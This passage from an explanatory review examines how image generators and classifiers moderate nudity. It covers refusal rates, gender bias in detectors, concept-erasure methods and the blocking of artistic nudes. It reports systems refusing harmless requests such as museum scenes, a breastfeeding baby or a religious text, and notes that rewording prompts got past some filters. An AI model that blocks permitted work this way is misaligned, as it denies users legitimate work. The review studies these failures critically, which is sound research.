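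A strict policy on sexual prompts does not necessarily affect every subject that involves bodies and clothes. DALL·E 3's API refused about a third of the harmless prompts about sexual content, yet the model returned pictures for nearly all the traditional clothes requested in *CuRe*.

Two recent systems in the stereotype test by Dai and colleagues differed widely in how often they returned no picture, and this difference also has little to do with sex. Google's Nano Banana 2 failed on about a fifth of all requests, including 44.0% of those about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 failed on 18 of 5,493 requests, or 0.3%.

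The researchers give four examples of prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused on all three attempts, and none contains sexual content, violence or insults. One asked for Persian people "described in terms of their social and cultural outlook", and another for a bartender "being described" after taking an order. The researchers think the combination of a group's name and a request to describe it triggered the refusals.

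Awkward wording may be part of the explanation. It isn't obvious what a picture of a social outlook would show, and "described" could make the prompt look like a request for text. The chat version of Nano Banana 2 answered some of the prompts about race and religion with text instead of a picture. But GPT Image 2 produced pictures for almost all the same prompts, so vague wording doesn't make a picture impossible. Google may also have been more cautious about these subjects.

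### Why a check may block more pictures of women

If an output check blocks more pictures of women than of men, the detector may be wrongly flagging harmless pictures of women, or the generator may be sexualizing women more often. The formula for training-data filters applies here too, except that the share of sexual images now describes what the generator draws. In this invented example, the detector catches 90% of sexual pictures of either sex:

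| Invented case | Generated pictures that are sexual | False positive rate | Blocked, per 1,000 | Sexual pictures among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1% | 2% | 29 | 9 |
| Women, with a biased detector | 1% | 7% | 78 | 9 |
| Women, with a sexualizing generator | 6.6% | 2% | 78 | 59 |

The check blocks the same number of pictures of women in both cases, but the remedies are different. A developer with a biased detector needs to retrain it. Making the detector more lenient would be the wrong response to a sexualizing generator, because users who asked for an ordinary portrait would receive the sexual pictures. The developer could find out which problem it has by having people review a sample of the blocked pictures.

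There is good evidence that some generation methods sexualize women. *Bias at the End of the Score* examined reward models, programs that score how good a picture looks or how well it matches the prompt. Developers use them to select training pictures, fine-tune generators and choose the best of several results. One of them, PickScore, was trained on people's choices of their favourites among generated images.

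The researchers used a fast generator to make a picture from an ordinary prompt, such as one for a woman holding a mobile phone. They then adjusted the starting noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score, leaving the generator unchanged, and compared the original picture with the higher-scoring one.

When pictures were optimised for PickScore, the share that a nudity classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With one generator, the overall rise was 25 points. In some published examples, the person wears less and less as the score rises, although the prompt stays the same.

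Part of the difference could come from bias against women in the nudity classifier. If it already gave women higher scores, a small change would more easily push a picture of a woman over the threshold. But bare skin as a share of the visible person also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. That measure does not depend on how a classifier scores sexual content, so much of the effect was probably real.

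*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found a similar difference in pictures that nobody had optimised this way. The researchers generated 26,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "front photo of an intelligent Black woman". In both versions, the women more often had bare necks and shoulders or visible cleavage, regardless of the trait in the prompt. A nudity classifier also flagged the women more often.

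This is weaker evidence. The researchers judged the clothing by eye and did not count it. Their classifier also has labels similar to those of NSFW-CNN, which wrongly flagged women more often than men in the audit by Leu and colleagues. The higher rate for women could therefore combine real differences in clothing with the classifier's mistakes.

Both causes probably operate in many systems. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 3 produced sexualized pictures of women in response to harmless prompts, so its output check must have flagged some of the pictures correctly.

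### Steering a picture away from sexual content

For these cases, OpenAI used its steering method, which redraws a flagged picture instead of blocking it. The method is a form of classifier guidance. In simplified form, each step of the new drawing becomes:

steered prediction = ordinary prediction − w × g

Here g is the direction of change that raises the classifier's "racy" score fastest, and w sets how strongly the system pushes in the opposite direction. The PickScore optimisation also followed a score step by step, but the researchers were trying to raise it.

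Suppose the first picture for OpenAI's picnic prompt shows a woman in a very low-cut top. A higher neckline might lower the score, so the system steers the new picture toward one, and the user gets a picnic scene with a more ordinary outfit.

OpenAI's figure of 0.7% for unwanted racy pictures at launch doesn't show how much steering helped, because the company didn't give the earlier rate. It said its tests relied on automatic classifiers. If it measured the result with the same classifier that did the steering, the 0.7% is too low, because steering would have left in the racy pictures that classifier misses, and the test wouldn't have counted them.

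Steering also hides the classifier's mistakes. In the invented case of the biased detector, 69 of the 78 flagged pictures of women were harmless. If the system simply blocked those 69, researchers could count the refusals. With steering, users would instead receive 69 altered pictures and have no way of knowing that an earlier version existed.

Steering might change more than clothes. LAION's classifier seemed to respond to women's faces, and if DALL·E 3's did too, steering could lower the score by making the person look less feminine. In a medical picture of a breast examination, it could lower the score by covering the patient's chest, which would hide what the picture was meant to show. OpenAI has not published a test of either possibility. It could test both by generating images from each flagged prompt with and without steering, starting from the same noise, and having people record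 what changed.

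## Removing nudity from a finished model

Unlike a prompt filter or an output check, concept erasure changes the model's own numerical settings, so every downloaded copy carries the change.

A developer could instead filter the training data and train again, but that takes an enormous amount of computing time. Erasure takes far less. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed several erasure methods on one graphics card. The slowest took 62 minutes, and their own, RECE, took 3.4 seconds.

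Erasure can also remove more nudity than filtering did in practice. Gong and colleagues tested models on I2P, a collection of 4,703 real users' prompts that often lead to inappropriate pictures, and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts, including feet and armpits. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 646 before erasure and 66 after erasure with RECE. Version 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, produced 485. It had finished its training under a loose filter, so a stricter one might have done better.

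### How the methods work

Some methods retrain part of the model's weights, the numerical settings it learned in training. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduced the best-known example, ESD, which needs only the word "nudity" and trains the model to move away from its own prediction for that word. Other methods also need pictures. SalUn, for example, uses sexual pictures to find the weights that matter most for nudity, then retrains those weights to connect the word with harmless pictures.

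A second family calculates the new weights directly. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) presents one such method, UCE, which edits only the layers that link text to image. These layers hold about 2% of the weights in the part of the model that draws the picture. Each layer multiplies a word's list of numbers by a table of weights, W, and UCE looks for the new table that makes this total as small as possible:

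total = Σ |W c − W_old c\*|² + λ₁ Σ |W d − W_old d|² + λ₂ |W − W_old|²

Here c is the list for a word to erase, such as "nudity", and c\* is the list for its replacement, often an empty prompt. The first term is small when the new table's output for "nudity" is close to the old table's output for the replacement. In the second term, d is the list for a word the developer wants to protect, and the term is small when the two tables give similar outputs for that word. The last term grows as the new table differs more from the old one. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The problem has an exact solution, which a computer can find in about a second.

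The same formula shows where side effects come from. If every list has length 1 and the developer protects no words, the edit changes another word's output by:

change = W_old (c\* − c) × (c · d) / (1 + λ₂)

The term c · d measures how much the two words' lists overlap. Suppose "woman" has an overlap of 0.5 with "nudity", an invented figure, and λ₂ is 0.1, the value that Gong and colleagues used. The edit then gives "nudity" 91% of the full change to its replacement and unintentionally gives "woman" 45% of the same change. If the developer protects "woman" with a λ₁ of 0.1, its share falls to 26%, while that of "nudity" falls only to 90%. Protecting "woman" barely weakens the edit to "nudity" in this example, but someone has to identify which words need protection.

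RECE starts with UCE's edit and repeats it to remove traces of nudity that the first pass missed.

The third group of methods steers each picture as the model generates it, without changing the weights. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) makes an extra prediction for words that describe forbidden content and subtracts part of that prediction. DALL·E 3's steering used a classifier instead. Users can set SLD's strength from "weak" to "max". Papers usually compare SLD with erasure methods, although it gives no protection once someone removes it from the code.

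### Female and male nudity

Gong and colleagues also counted female and male body parts separately in the I2P pictures. The percentages here follow from their counts:

| Method | Female parts | Reduction | Male parts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 204 | – | 56 | – |
| ESD | 15 | 93% | 13 | 77% |
| UCE | 37 | 82% | 27 | 52% |
| SLD, medium | 77 | 62% | 37 | 34% |
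| Concept ablation | 7 | 97% | 19 | 66% |
| RECE | 8 | 96% | 10 | 82% |
| Selective Amnesia | 48 | 76% | 4 | 93% |

Every method except Selective Amnesia removed a larger share of the female body parts than of the male ones. To find out why, the researchers generated 60 pictures with the original model using the prompt "nudity". NudeNet detected 89 female parts and one male part in them, so a method that erases whatever the model produces for "nudity" mostly erases naked women.

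This explanation is convincing, but the gap depends partly on what counts as nudity. Of the 56 male body parts in the original pictures, 46 were bare chests, which many content policies allow, so leaving some of them in place could be the right result. Genitals are a fairer comparison, though the numbers are small. Concept ablation, a method that retrains the model to treat one subject like another, reduced the count from 21 to 1 for women and left it at 10 for men. RECE reduced it from 21 to 0 for women and from 10 to 4 for men.

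NudeNet tends to label male chests as female breasts, so a few of the 48 "female" parts left by Selective Amnesia could belong to men. This may explain part of the exception.

Erasing male nudity less thoroughly than female nudity leaves men less protected from abuse. A method focused on women's bodies may also change harmless pictures of women. Gong and colleagues did not test this, because they counted only exposed body parts. Developers could try erasing "nude man" and "nude woman" separately to see whether male nudity is then erased as thoroughly as female nudity.

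### Feet, armpits and bellies

The largest comparison of these methods measured damage to ordinary body features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored each one like this:

score = share of sexual parts removed − share of other parts removed

The sexual parts are breasts, genitals and buttocks, and the others include feet, armpits and bellies. A method that removes 90% of the sexual parts and 80% of the others scores 10 points.

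| Method | What it changes | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium | Nothing in the model (steering) | 12.03 |
| ESD-x | Layers that link text to image | 10.33 |
| SLD, max | Nothing in the model (stronger steering) | 3.81 |
| UCE | Layers that link text to image | 3.41 |
| ESD-u | The other layers | −0.30 |
| SalUn | Weights that matter most for sexual pictures | −6.38 |

SalUn did worst of the 13 methods and removed ordinary body parts at a higher rate than sexual ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because SalUn learns what nudity is from sexual pictures, which also show the rest of the body, and so treats the whole body as nudity. MACE, another of the methods, also learns from sexual pictures but uses masks to pick out the relevant area, and its score of 3.46 fits their explanation.

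The two versions of ESD differ mainly in which layers they retrain. Retraining the layers that link text to the image mostly changes how the model responds to words, while the other layers help draw bodies whatever the prompt. That could be why ESD-u preserved fewer ordinary features, but UCE's low score shows that the choice of layers isn't the only factor.

The score is zero both for a method that removes everything and for one that does nothing. SPM, a small add-on to the model, scored a respectable 6.19, but in another of the paper's tests it removed only about 8% of the nude pictures from I2P. The score also relies on NudeNet, which counted exposed parts. If a method puts a shirt and shoes on a naked person, the belly, armpits and feet disappear from the count even though nothing has gone wrong. Prompts for bare feet on a beach would better test whether the model can still draw feet.

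SalUn also shows that erasing more nudity can lower image quality. With 20 training pictures, it removed 25% of the nude pictures generated from I2P prompts, and with 1,000 it removed 97%. Over the same range, its FID on ordinary captions worsened from 17.9 to 23.7.

### Pictures with nobody in them

A method for removing nudity can pass a nudity test if the edited model draws no person. When a developer uses UCE to replace "nudity" with an empty prompt, the model has no instruction to draw anyone. Gong and colleagues found that the prompt "nudity" then produced landscapes or other unrelated pictures. NudeNet finds no exposed body parts in a landscape, so the test counts the picture as a success.

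In November 2026, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, proposed counting these pictures separately. A vision-language model sorts each result into "safe", "partial", "full" or "not relevant". For nudity, the last label covers pictures in which no recognisable person remains. The table gives the results for 79 prompts designed to provoke nudity, with "safe" and "partial" combined:

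| Method | Safe or partial | Full nudity | No recognisable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 45.6% | 50.6% | 3.8% |
| ESD | 78.5% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| UCE | 46.8% | 49.4% | 3.8% |
| RECE | 54.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| SLD, max | 57.0% | 31.6% | 11.4% |
| Kil and colleagues' method | 96.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

RECE would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for full nudity, although nearly half its pictures were missing the person. How often the person goes missing depends heavily on the prompts. On a different set of 1,000 prompts, the person was missing from only 4.2% of RECE's pictures.

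The new labels seem reliable for this purpose because they matched people's judgements on 93% of 43 sexual pictures. Still, the same researchers designed both the measure and the method that scores best on it.

Producing a landscape instead of the requested image is a much bigger problem when the request is for a swimmer or a life-drawing class than when it is for pornography. Kil and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test whether such harmless requests are affected, because it gives only overall quality scores for ordinary captions.

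*VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet also makes the opposite mistake, frequently flagging censored or non-explicit pictures as nude, and uses a vision-language model instead for that reason. Gong's and Chen's body-part counts both rely on NudeNet, so they may contain the same error.

### Related subjects, gender and ethnicity

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, measured whether a model can still draw harmless subjects that resemble the erased one. For sexual content, one of these subjects was "intimacy". The scores below average seven categories of unsafe material, including violence and hate, so they don't isolate nudity:

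| Model | Similar harmless subjects drawn successfully |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 63.1% |
| + UCE | 61.9% |
| + concept ablation | 58.6% |
| + MACE | 57.0% |
| + ESD | 48.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 73.2% |
| + Forget-Me-Not | 24.3% |

ESD lost about 15 percentage points, and Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to ignore the erased word, lost 49. The losses were much smaller for unrelated objects such as bicycles, at about 3 points for ESD and 17 for Forget-Me-Not. A developer who checked only everyday objects would miss most of the damage.

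Wei and colleagues also tested for gender bias. They generated matching pictures of "a person", "a man" and "a woman", then scored how much more similar the "person" picture was to the man than to the woman. After they erased unsafe subjects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score rose from 0.005 to between 0.006 and 0.011, depending on the method.

These changes are tiny, and the paper gives no margin of error. When the researchers measured similarity using the pictures' structure instead of CLIP, the score rose for concept ablation and MACE but fell for ESD and UCE. The change also isn't specific to sexual content, since ESD changed the CLIP-based score more when it erased objects such as clocks and cats than when it erased unsafe material.

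The results for ethnicity are just as mixed. After UCE erased unsafe subjects, the default person's resemblance to white rather than Asian people rose from 0.021 to 0.035, the largest rise in this group. EMMA reports that ESD consistently worsened ethnic bias, but the paper's tables mostly show the bias staying the same or falling. The paper therefore provides good evidence that erasure harms related subjects, but weak evidence that it makes women or ethnic minorities rarer.

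A developer who finds such a shift could correct it with a second edit. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* reports that its technique improved the balance of women and men in pictures of professions and left the rest of each scene intact.

### Protecting neighbouring subjects

The choice of replacement makes a large difference. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased subjects from a set of 25 (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment) and tested the model on all 25 after each erasure. Erasing a subject mostly harmed the model's ability to depict closely related ones. For example, erasing "English springer" harmed other dog breeds but didn't affect most vehicles and buildings.

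They then compared replacements for the subject being erased. A synonym caused little damage but failed to erase the subject, while an empty prompt erased it but also damaged related subjects. Replacing the subject with a close relative, such as "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel", worked best.

Bui and colleagues built a method that automatically searches for a good replacement. In one test, they erased five kinds of object and checked whether the model could still draw five others. The original model succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% after editing with their method and 49.5% after editing with UCE. UCE removed the unwanted objects completely, while their method erased slightly less.

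For nudity, the search selected replacements such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". NudeNet found exposed parts in 1.53% of the new method's I2P pictures, compared with 2.36% for ESD and 3.42% for UCE, and the new method preserved more feet than either. Erasing nudity also did little harm to most of the 25 test subjects, but this isn't very reassuring because the set contains no bodies, the subjects most closely related to nudity.

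Breasts are the hardest body part to protect when removing nudity from a model. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) measured how closely the model associates different words and found that "nudity" was strongly linked to "female breast", while "person" and "body" were more strongly linked to "feet". Protecting the word "person" may therefore preserve the model's ability to depict feet but not breasts, so it could still fail to produce a picture of a breast examination. The paper's method looks for the subjects that an edit affects most and protects those.

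Other researchers give the model a clothed alternative. *VisualErase* trains on 109 pairs in which the clothed version keeps the same person, pose and scene. Kil and colleagues' method finds the part of the picture that is becoming sexual and steers only that part, for example from "naked body" toward "clothed person". This probably helps explain why so few people disappear from the pictures. Neither approach suits medical pictures that have to show bare skin.

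*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) shows pictures of yoga and showering that a model could still generate after nudity was erased from it. These are the right kinds of subject to test, but a few chosen examples can't show how often the method succeeds. No published test seems to have counted how often a model can still draw a breast examination, a mastectomy scar or a nursing mother after such an erasure.

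### Newer models

Nearly all these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The teams led by Gong, Chen and Bui all used it for their main tests, as did *VisualErase* in October 2026. Using the same model makes methods easy to compare, but what it draws for "nudity" depends on its training data. A newer model trained on filtered pictures might draw something quite different, and the gap between female and male nudity could also change.

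Some methods work on newer systems. Kil and colleagues tested theirs on Stable Diffusion 3 with prompts for several kinds of harmful content. Their method raised the share of acceptable pictures from 41.2% to 65.0%, compared with 51.0% for RECE and 48.6% for UCE. It helped less than it had on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it raised the average from 35.0% to 73.6%.

Settings may not transfer between models either. *Empty SPACE* (2026) found that the word "nudity" was enough to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that on larger models its method worked better with more specific descriptions.

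Researchers have also worked on other kinds of generators. *ScaleErasure* (2026) covers generators that build a picture in stages of increasing resolution. It reports that its method left the fewest nude body parts of the methods compared and kept backgrounds largely unchanged. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) tested its method on the video generator Wan2.2-5B, where nudity remained in 11.1% of results, compared with 18.6% for an earlier method that also retrains the model and 55.5% for a simple instruction to avoid nudity. The paper describes nudity as "deeply entangled with human structure" and therefore difficult to suppress without harming pictures of people.

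Tests on newer models mostly measure how much nudity remains and overall image quality. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), for instance, tests Stable Diffusion 3 on 200 ordinary captions and measures how well the images match the text. Nobody appears to have repeated Gong and colleagues' count of female and male nudity on a recent model, or Chen and colleagues' comparison of body features. Repeating either would require only a set of prompts and a better detector than NudeNet.

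## Nudes in art

Titian's *Venus of Urbino* (1538) shows a naked woman lying on a bed and looking at the viewer, as do many pornographic photographs. A filter that detects bare breasts will find them in both. Much of what separates the painting from the photographs is outside the image: who made it, why, and where people see it.

Philosophers disagree about where the line between erotic art and pornography is, and whether there is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Erotic Art*, Roger Scruton held that pornography shows sexual anatomy in detail and turns people into objects, while erotic art conveys a personality. He thought the focus of the Titian is the woman's face. A program could apply part of this test, since a face is visible. But LAION's classifier seems to have learned almost the reverse, treating women's faces as a sign of sexual content, since its heat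 maps centred on them.

Jerrold Levinson's test is harder to program because no classifier can measure intent from pixels. He argued that art invites viewers to attend to how a picture is made, while pornography leads them to ignore this, so nothing can succeed as both. *Erotic art* (Levinson, 1998), an earlier encyclopedia entry, also said that pornography lacks artistic intent and aims to degrade its subject, usually a woman.

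Hans Maes replied that a maker can aim for both responses, as long as they come at different times or from different viewers. Some philosophers go further and accept pornographic art as a kind of erotic art. The French novel *Thérèse philosophe* (1748) uses its many sex scenes to set out a materialist philosophy, although art historians often say that pornography has only one purpose. *A Lady on the Street but a Freak in the Bed* traces the distinction to social class, at least in 16th-century Italy.

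A developer who trains a classifier still has to label each nude one way or the other.

### Three classifiers and 3,316 artworks

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* tested three public classifiers on three collections of pictures. The paper treated every artwork as safe, so each artwork a classifier flagged counted as a mistake. It acknowledged that some artists deliberately blur the line between art and pornography, and a reader who considers some of the works pornographic would count fewer mistakes.

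The first collection held 143 contemporary works that social media platforms, most often Instagram, had removed between 2016 and 2023. Nearly 80 artists had given them to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals. The second held 3,173 works from the online collection WikiArt with the tag "female-nude" or "male-nude". The third held 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit, all of them recent to reduce the chance that a classifier had been trained on them.

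The classifiers were OpenNSFW2, which Yahoo uses; Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble; and a version of NudeNet that rates the whole picture instead of drawing boxes.

| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed 27.8% of the pornography. It flagged less art because it was more permissive about nudity in general, not because it recognised art better. NudeNet made almost as few mistakes on WikiArt and missed only 4.2% of the pornography. Given 100 censored artworks and 100 pornographic pictures, Private Detector would get about 49 wrong and NudeNet about 39. A fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until both flagged the same share of art, then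 measure how much pornography each caught.

The three classifiers often gave different results. Only 5 of the 143 censored works were flagged by all three, and 55 by none, so whether the other 83 were flagged depended on which classifier a platform used. For WikiArt, the results differed on 1,171 works, or 37%.

All three classifiers made more mistakes on the censored art than on WikiArt. This may be partly because platforms had already removed these works, possibly with similar software, so the collection probably contains more difficult cases than contemporary art in general. Also, about two-thirds of the works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, which look more like pornographic images. The researchers add that the classifiers may have trained on some of the famous WikiArt paintings.

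### Period and sex

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about the same rate, 35.0% for women and 35.7% for men. The table gives the share of WikiArt nudes flagged, with women first:

| Period | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 10.3% / 8.0% | 50.8% / 42.0% | 9.7% / 7.3% |
| 1800–1850 | 13.4% / 9.8% | 45.5% / 55.7% | 6.2% / 3.3% |
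| 1850–1900 | 11.8% / 8.4% | 38.9% / 44.3% | 9.7% / 6.1% |
| 1900–1950 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 36.9% / 34.0% | 8.1% / 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 31.0% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9% / 1.0% | 20.6% / 17.9% | 5.6% / 2.1% |

OpenNSFW2 showed the clearest trend, flagging about half of the female nudes from before 1800 and a fifth of those from this century. Older painters generally aimed for lifelike flesh, while many modern ones flattened or broke up the body, so the classifier may be responding to realism. The researchers did not test this but suggest comparing media and movements in future work.

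All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt works, and 75 of these (92.6%) showed at least one woman. The collection's imbalance explains most of that percentage, since it had about four times as many female nudes as male ones. If the classifiers had flagged female and male nudes at the same rate, about 65 of the 81 would have shown a woman. At least five of the 81 show both sexes, and if such works are equally common in the whole collection, the expected number rises to about 69.

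A smaller gap remains, and it appears real. Among the 81 works, those with women outnumber those with men by 75 to 11, or 6.8 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in the collection. A work showing a woman was about 1.7 times as likely to be on the list as one showing a man. OpenNSFW2 has little influence on this figure because it flagged so many works that the other two classifiers mostly determined which ones were on the list.

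The painter Zinaida Serebriakova accounts for 11 of the 81 works on the list, although the collection included only 53 of her works. It included 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, and only three of those are on the list. If all 11 of Serebriakova's works show women, leaving her out would lower the 1.7 to about 1.5. The researchers take her case as evidence that classifiers penalise certain styles. Her choice of poses could also be responsible, and in a collection with many artists, one of them will always have the most works flagged.

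### Retraining, and a comparison with words

The researchers first tried to repair the classifiers by training them further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. All three then classified more than 95% of new pictures from those two sources correctly, but they remained unreliable on the censored art. The share of that art that passed fell from 65.3% to 64.3% for NudeNet and from 78.5% to 57.9% for Private Detector, and rose from 52.1% to 57.9% for OpenNSFW2.

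The retrained classifiers may have learned to tell paintings from photographs, which would work well on images from WikiArt and Reddit but fail on art photographs. The researchers concluded that the picture alone may not contain enough information to classify it.

Their second repair used CLIP without further training. They wrote five phrases for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity" and "Adult Material", and five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Human Form in Art". CLIP measured how similar each picture was to every phrase. The researchers gave closer phrases more weight and labeled the picture as pornography or art according to which group had the larger total. Results improved as they added phrases.

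With all ten, the method wrongly flagged 15.3% of the censored art and 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, and missed 17.2% of the pornography. These error rates are lower than Private Detector's on all three collections. Compared with NudeNet, the method made less than half as many mistakes on censored art but missed four times as much pornography. For a developer who mainly handles classical paintings, NudeNet would make fewer mistakes overall. On a set of 100 WikiArt nudes and 100 pornographic pictures, it would make about 12 mistakes, compared with 19 for CLIP.

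None of the pornographic pictures that CLIP missed showed intercourse. Most showed carefully lit women in refined poses, so CLIP seems to have treated polish as a sign of art. This resembles the class distinction that philosophers and historians argue about, and it could favour professional pornographers over amateur artists.

The added text was the same ten phrases for every picture, and CLIP received no titles, artists' names or museum labels. The method therefore still classifies pictures by appearance, without the context that people rely on in borderline cases. The version of CLIP tested had been trained on captioned web pictures, which may well have included famous nudes from WikiArt with captions calling them art. The researchers did not report the method's errors separately for women and men.

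### From moderation to training data

These were tests of moderation tools, and nobody trained an image generator on the results. Judging by these figures, if a developer used such a classifier to filter training data, the artistic nudes a model generates could change more by period than by sex. NudeNet would reduce women's share of the WikiArt nudes only from about 80% to 79.5%. But in a hypothetical collection of 100 female nudes from before 1800 and 100 from this century, OpenNSFW2 would leave about 49 of the older works and 79 of the newer ones, reducing the older works' share from 50% to 38%.

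A real collection would also contain many copies of the best-known paintings, along with book covers, museum photographs and parodies. Even a strict filter might leave enough of these for a model to learn Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*, but remove all of a lesser-known painter's nudes.

### Asking generators for famous nudes

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) provides the best direct evidence about generators. All three researchers had also worked on the classifier study. They tested 161 prompts on three Stability AI generators, Midjourney, and DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. Thirty of the prompts concerned artistic nudity, including African, Indian and Australian traditions.

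Every generator blocked every prompt that contained "nude" or a word derived from it, including "a revisitation of Amedeo Modigliani's Reclining Nude" and a request for a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. When prompts left out the word, Stability AI's generators produced versions of *The Birth of Venus* and the *Venus of Urbino*, and Midjourney produced a version of Michelangelo's *David*. These pictures contained some nudity, but the output checks did not block them.

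A famous nude's chances therefore depended partly on its title. Botticelli's painting has a title that a word list accepts, and Modigliani's does not.

DALL·E 3 was the strictest generator, moderating 83% of the art prompts in some way. That figure includes replies asking for a more specific prompt as well as refusals. The researchers submitted each prompt only once to each generator, so chance may have affected the results. Many of the audit's prompts also asked for a "hyperrealistic" picture, which could have made an output check more likely to flag the image.

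The blocks did not always match the companies' published rules. OpenAI and Midjourney banned even non-explicit nudity. Stability AI's rules mentioned only explicit nudity, but its generators still rejected the word. Four of the five generators also refused "a breastfeeding baby", a subject that painters of the Virgin and Child have shown for centuries.

In *This Prompt Contains Prohibited Words*, the art historian Zweig (2025) describes giving DALL·E 2 an account of the Adoration of the Magi by the poet Prudentius, written around the year 400. DALL·E 2 rejected the text, which mentions the child Christ "on the virgin's breast" and the mother's "pure womb". Changing "virgin" to "the virgin Mary" did not help. The system produced a picture only after Zweig shortened this to "Mary", replaced "breast" with "lap" and deleted "womb".

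Zweig also found that DALL·E 2 accepted "the crucifixion" but refused a plain description of a man nailed to a cross with a wound in his side. A prompt that names a subject can therefore pass a filter that blocks a description of it. These are one person's trials on a generator from 2022, so they show how a refusal can happen but don't measure how common refusals are.

*Censorship, AI and the War on Context* describes Midjourney refusing to write a description of the plaque NASA sent into space in 1972, which carries a line drawing of a naked man and woman. On Adobe's forum, the thread *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines* (2022) includes a complaint from Steven Williams, who wanted to edit only the backgrounds of photographs. Williams photographs classic nudes, and museums have shown the work. Another user, who edits photographs of models, said that about one in ten of the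 user-guideline errors involved a fully clothed woman, for instance in a T-shirt and shorts, and that the errors never occurred with men. A third user had met the problem only two or three times, so it is hard to know what is typical.

In *Why is it that when I work with a photo*, a March 2026 exchange, a user reported that Photoshop's generator produced nothing even when asked to cover up a nude model.

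No published study appears to have counted how often generators add clothes to famous nudes, or to have repeated Riccio and colleagues' audit on 2026 generators.

### Checks that consider context

OpenAI describes the check in ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, as a model trained to reason about both the company's policies and the intent behind a prompt. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual pictures, the system blocked 89.1%, answered 10.4% with a safe picture and let 0.52% through. OpenAI published no matching test with harmless prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the new check allows prompts for nudes like Modigliani's.

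A model that can recognise art may still block it if its instructions make no exception for art. In *Censorship of Figurative Art and AI-Algorithms* (2026), a painter showed ChatGPT a nude and asked whether it was pornographic. ChatGPT said it was not, citing the non-explicit pose and the tradition of fine art. In a sample verdict from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an AI judge correctly described a picture as a white female statue, but ruled that its visible breasts and buttocks violated the nudity policy.

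The two models classified different sets of pictures, one by whether they were pornographic and the other by whether they broke a rule on nudity. The second model's result also matters for concept erasure. If researchers use such a model to score their erasure methods, a method that stops an image generator from drawing classical statues will get credit for improving safety.

### Whether to block artistic nudes

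One practical reason to block artistic nudes is that anyone can add "art" to a prompt, just as they can add "medical". *ForceForget* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that art-related phrases, such as "full body concept art illustration", can lead Stable Diffusion to produce sexual pictures even when the prompt mentions nothing sexual. An exception for prompts that mention art would therefore let through sexual pictures whether or not users asked for them.

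Generators also differ from museums because they can create new pictures of real people. A generator could, for example, put a classmate's face on the body in Titian's painting. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could make sexual deepfakes more convincing. Asking for an oil painting does not remove the harm to the person shown. Painters have often shown Cupid and the infant Christ naked, but Adobe (2026) forbids users from depicting nude minors at all. Few developers would want to rely on a classifier to distinguish cherubs from other naked children.

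People who only want to see a famous nude can also find it through image search. Riccio and colleagues report that Google's image search returned thousands of results for every prompt in their audit. They accept that generators may need stricter rules than search engines because generators make new pictures, but they question who decides what counts as harmful.

Search doesn't help much when someone wants to make something new, such as a teacher's illustration of how Botticelli posed his figures or a painter's study for a canvas. Moderation can also cost artists their income. In Hyperallergic's *Meta's Anti-Nudity Algorithms Go After AI Artists*, one digital artist said that Twitter, which had been her main platform for finding buyers and contacts, had permanently marked her account as sensitive and hidden her work from followers. That was a social network's decision, but a professional who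 relies on a generator for editing faces a smaller version of the same problem.

Riccio and colleagues also argue that American companies are exporting a Puritan view of the body to cultures that do not share it. Their audit can't establish this, because the only non-American company it covered was Britain's Stability AI, whose generators also rejected the word "nude". The narrower point that rejecting a museum scene because of one word protects nobody is well supported.

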